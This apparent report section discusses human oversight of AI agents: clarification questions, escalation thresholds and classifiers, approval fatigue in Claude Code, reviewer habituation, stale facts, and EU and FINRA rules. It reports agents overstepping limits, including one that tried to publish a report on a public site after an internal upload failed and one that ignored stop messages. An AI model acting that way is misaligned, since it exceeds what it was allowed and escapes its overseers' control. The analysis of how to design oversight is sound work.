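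The answers an agent receives can also mislead it. About 9% of the simulated users' replies contradicted the task, and agents that received such a reply scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In comparisons of runs of the same task with and without a question, four models did better when they asked and five did worse.

Whether a model asks for clarification can also depend on the wording around a request. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), chat assistants averaged 24.2% for asking clarifying questions, while the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit. A company that adds several pages of its own instructions should therefore test whether its agent still asks.

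Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, its decision to ask or not was correct 83.95% of the time. The second figure is needed because an agent that asked about every instruction would score 100% on the first.

All of these tests concern unclear requests or missing requirements, which an attentive reader could notice. An agent with an outdated credit limit in its context has a clear request and a definite number, so it has no reason to ask.

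### The agent, a threshold or a verifier

A company can't leave escalation to the model's own judgement. The model may detect ambiguities that would be hard to write a rule for, such as two emails matching the same description, but the facts may be outdated even when it doesn't escalate.

A fixed threshold, such as the insurer's $5,000 limit for unreviewed claims, is more predictable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has one in its auto mode, where a classifier checks actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress.

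A threshold responds only to what it measures, so a limit on payment amount can't correct an outdated estimate. A limit on the age of evidence addresses the problem more directly. For example, the software might have to reread any vendor record more than an hour old before making a payment, and hold the payment if the reread fails.

An outside verifier, such as Claude Code's classifier or PolicyGuard's second model, can apply rules that need judgement, but it costs more to run than a threshold and makes mistakes. A company could combine the three by using code to check facts and limits, using a verifier for rules that need judgement, and letting the agent ask about anything else.

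An agent may look for another route after a failure or a refusal. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a related problem with refusals. Trying another route may be helpful if the reviewer objected to one tool, but it oversteps if the reviewer objected to the purpose of the action. A refusal should therefore record which of the two the reviewer meant.

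### Approval fatigue

Escalation helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

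In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

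Anthropic used these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have taken less care than they would at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

The classifier's success doesn't carry over to actions based on outdated information, because these commands were obviously dangerous. A payment to a vendor that the purchasing department blocked an hour ago looks like any other payment.

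Reviewers of real code show a similar trend over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers assessed agents' changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

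The agents may have become better at coding, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. But reviewers approved more work from several different agents, which makes an improvement in any single agent a less likely explanation.

People can also be overconfident about work they did with an AI tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

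### Why more prompts can weaken review

Frequent prompts lead people to pay less attention to them and to switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants the agent to have wider permissions.

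*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not explain what the action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

The usual reply is to ask less often and only about risky actions. The testers caught 17% of harmful actions early in their sessions and 5% late. Suppose reviewers catch 5% when they see every action, and 17% of the harmful actions they are shown when they see only a selection. Reviewing the selection then catches more harmful actions overall if it includes more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. A fairly crude filter could therefore improve on a prompt for every action.

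Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Still, catching 17% of dangerous commands is poor, so the remaining prompts have to be better.

### What the reviewer needs to see

In Bhadane and colleagues' commercial-property example, the agent first describes three departures from the insurer's guidelines as "one material issue" and recommends approval. Relying on that summary, a junior underwriter with no authority over a policy of that size approves it.

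Their design stores the three departures as facts and the agent's description as a separate assertion, so the description can't replace the facts. The software can then detect the contradiction between them and escalate the case. Summaries that pass through several agents can lose still more information, as the experiments on handoffs and the examples of context collapse showed.

A request to approve the insurance claim that rose from $4,800 to $7,200 could look like this, with invented times and version numbers:

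| Item | Now | Source and time | When the agent approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | **$7,200** | Adjuster's report, today 10:15 | $4,800 |
| Limit for unreviewed claims | $5,000 | Claims policy version 3, read today 11:02 | $5,000 |
| Ways to recover a wrong payment | Ask the claimant to repay | Payment rules, read today 11:02 | Same |
| Agent's recommendation | Pay | Written Monday 09:30 | – |

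The reviewer can see at once that the recommendation is older than the new estimate. With only the agent's text, they would have to think to ask for the date. The row on recovery is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could reverse the action. It also warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, so the request should contain only the few facts the decision depends on, with any changes marked.

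### Facts that change while a case waits

The facts behind an escalated case can change while it waits for review. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent submitting a change and the reviewer responding rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. If payments waited equally long, and the facts relevant to each changed once a day on average, the chance that those facts changed before the reviewer responded would rise from about 15% to about 43%.

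After a reviewer approves an action, the software should check it again before carrying it out. In Wang and colleagues' method, the approval creates a new permission, and the software then reruns every check. The software should also confirm that the reviewer still has authority, since they may have changed jobs or handed over the case. A state-bound approval further requires the software to compare the current facts with those the reviewer saw.

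If a relevant fact has changed, the case may need another review, which takes more time. Let q be the chance of a relevant change during each wait. If every such change sends the case back, the average number of reviews per case is

1 / (1 − q).

This gives about 1.2 reviews for a wait of 3.9 hours and 1.75 for a wait of 13.5 hours. Long queues create extra reviews, which make the queues longer. A company can limit this by sending a case back only if the change affects the decision, and by refreshing the facts when the reviewer opens the request.

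### Oversight duties in the EU and the United States

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Guda and colleagues explain that this duty increases with the system's autonomy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, or the company that deploys the system can add them. Overseers must be able to stop the system, so an agent that nobody can stop would breach the article even if it never made a mistake.

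The article also requires that the system allow its overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse its output. A prompt that people approve without reading is arguably not effective oversight. A stop control also has to work outside the agent's own conversation. Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop had no effect, and she had to shut down the processes on her computer to stop it.

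The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's authority among the main risks. The chapter suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's decisions and how to restrict its actions, but doesn't specify which actions need approval. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) adds that this material creates no new legal requirements. Existing rules, including the duty to maintain a reasonable system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

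FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), its suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. A firm that followed this last suggestion would have no agent payments to escalate, but its agents could still give outdated information to the employees who make payments.
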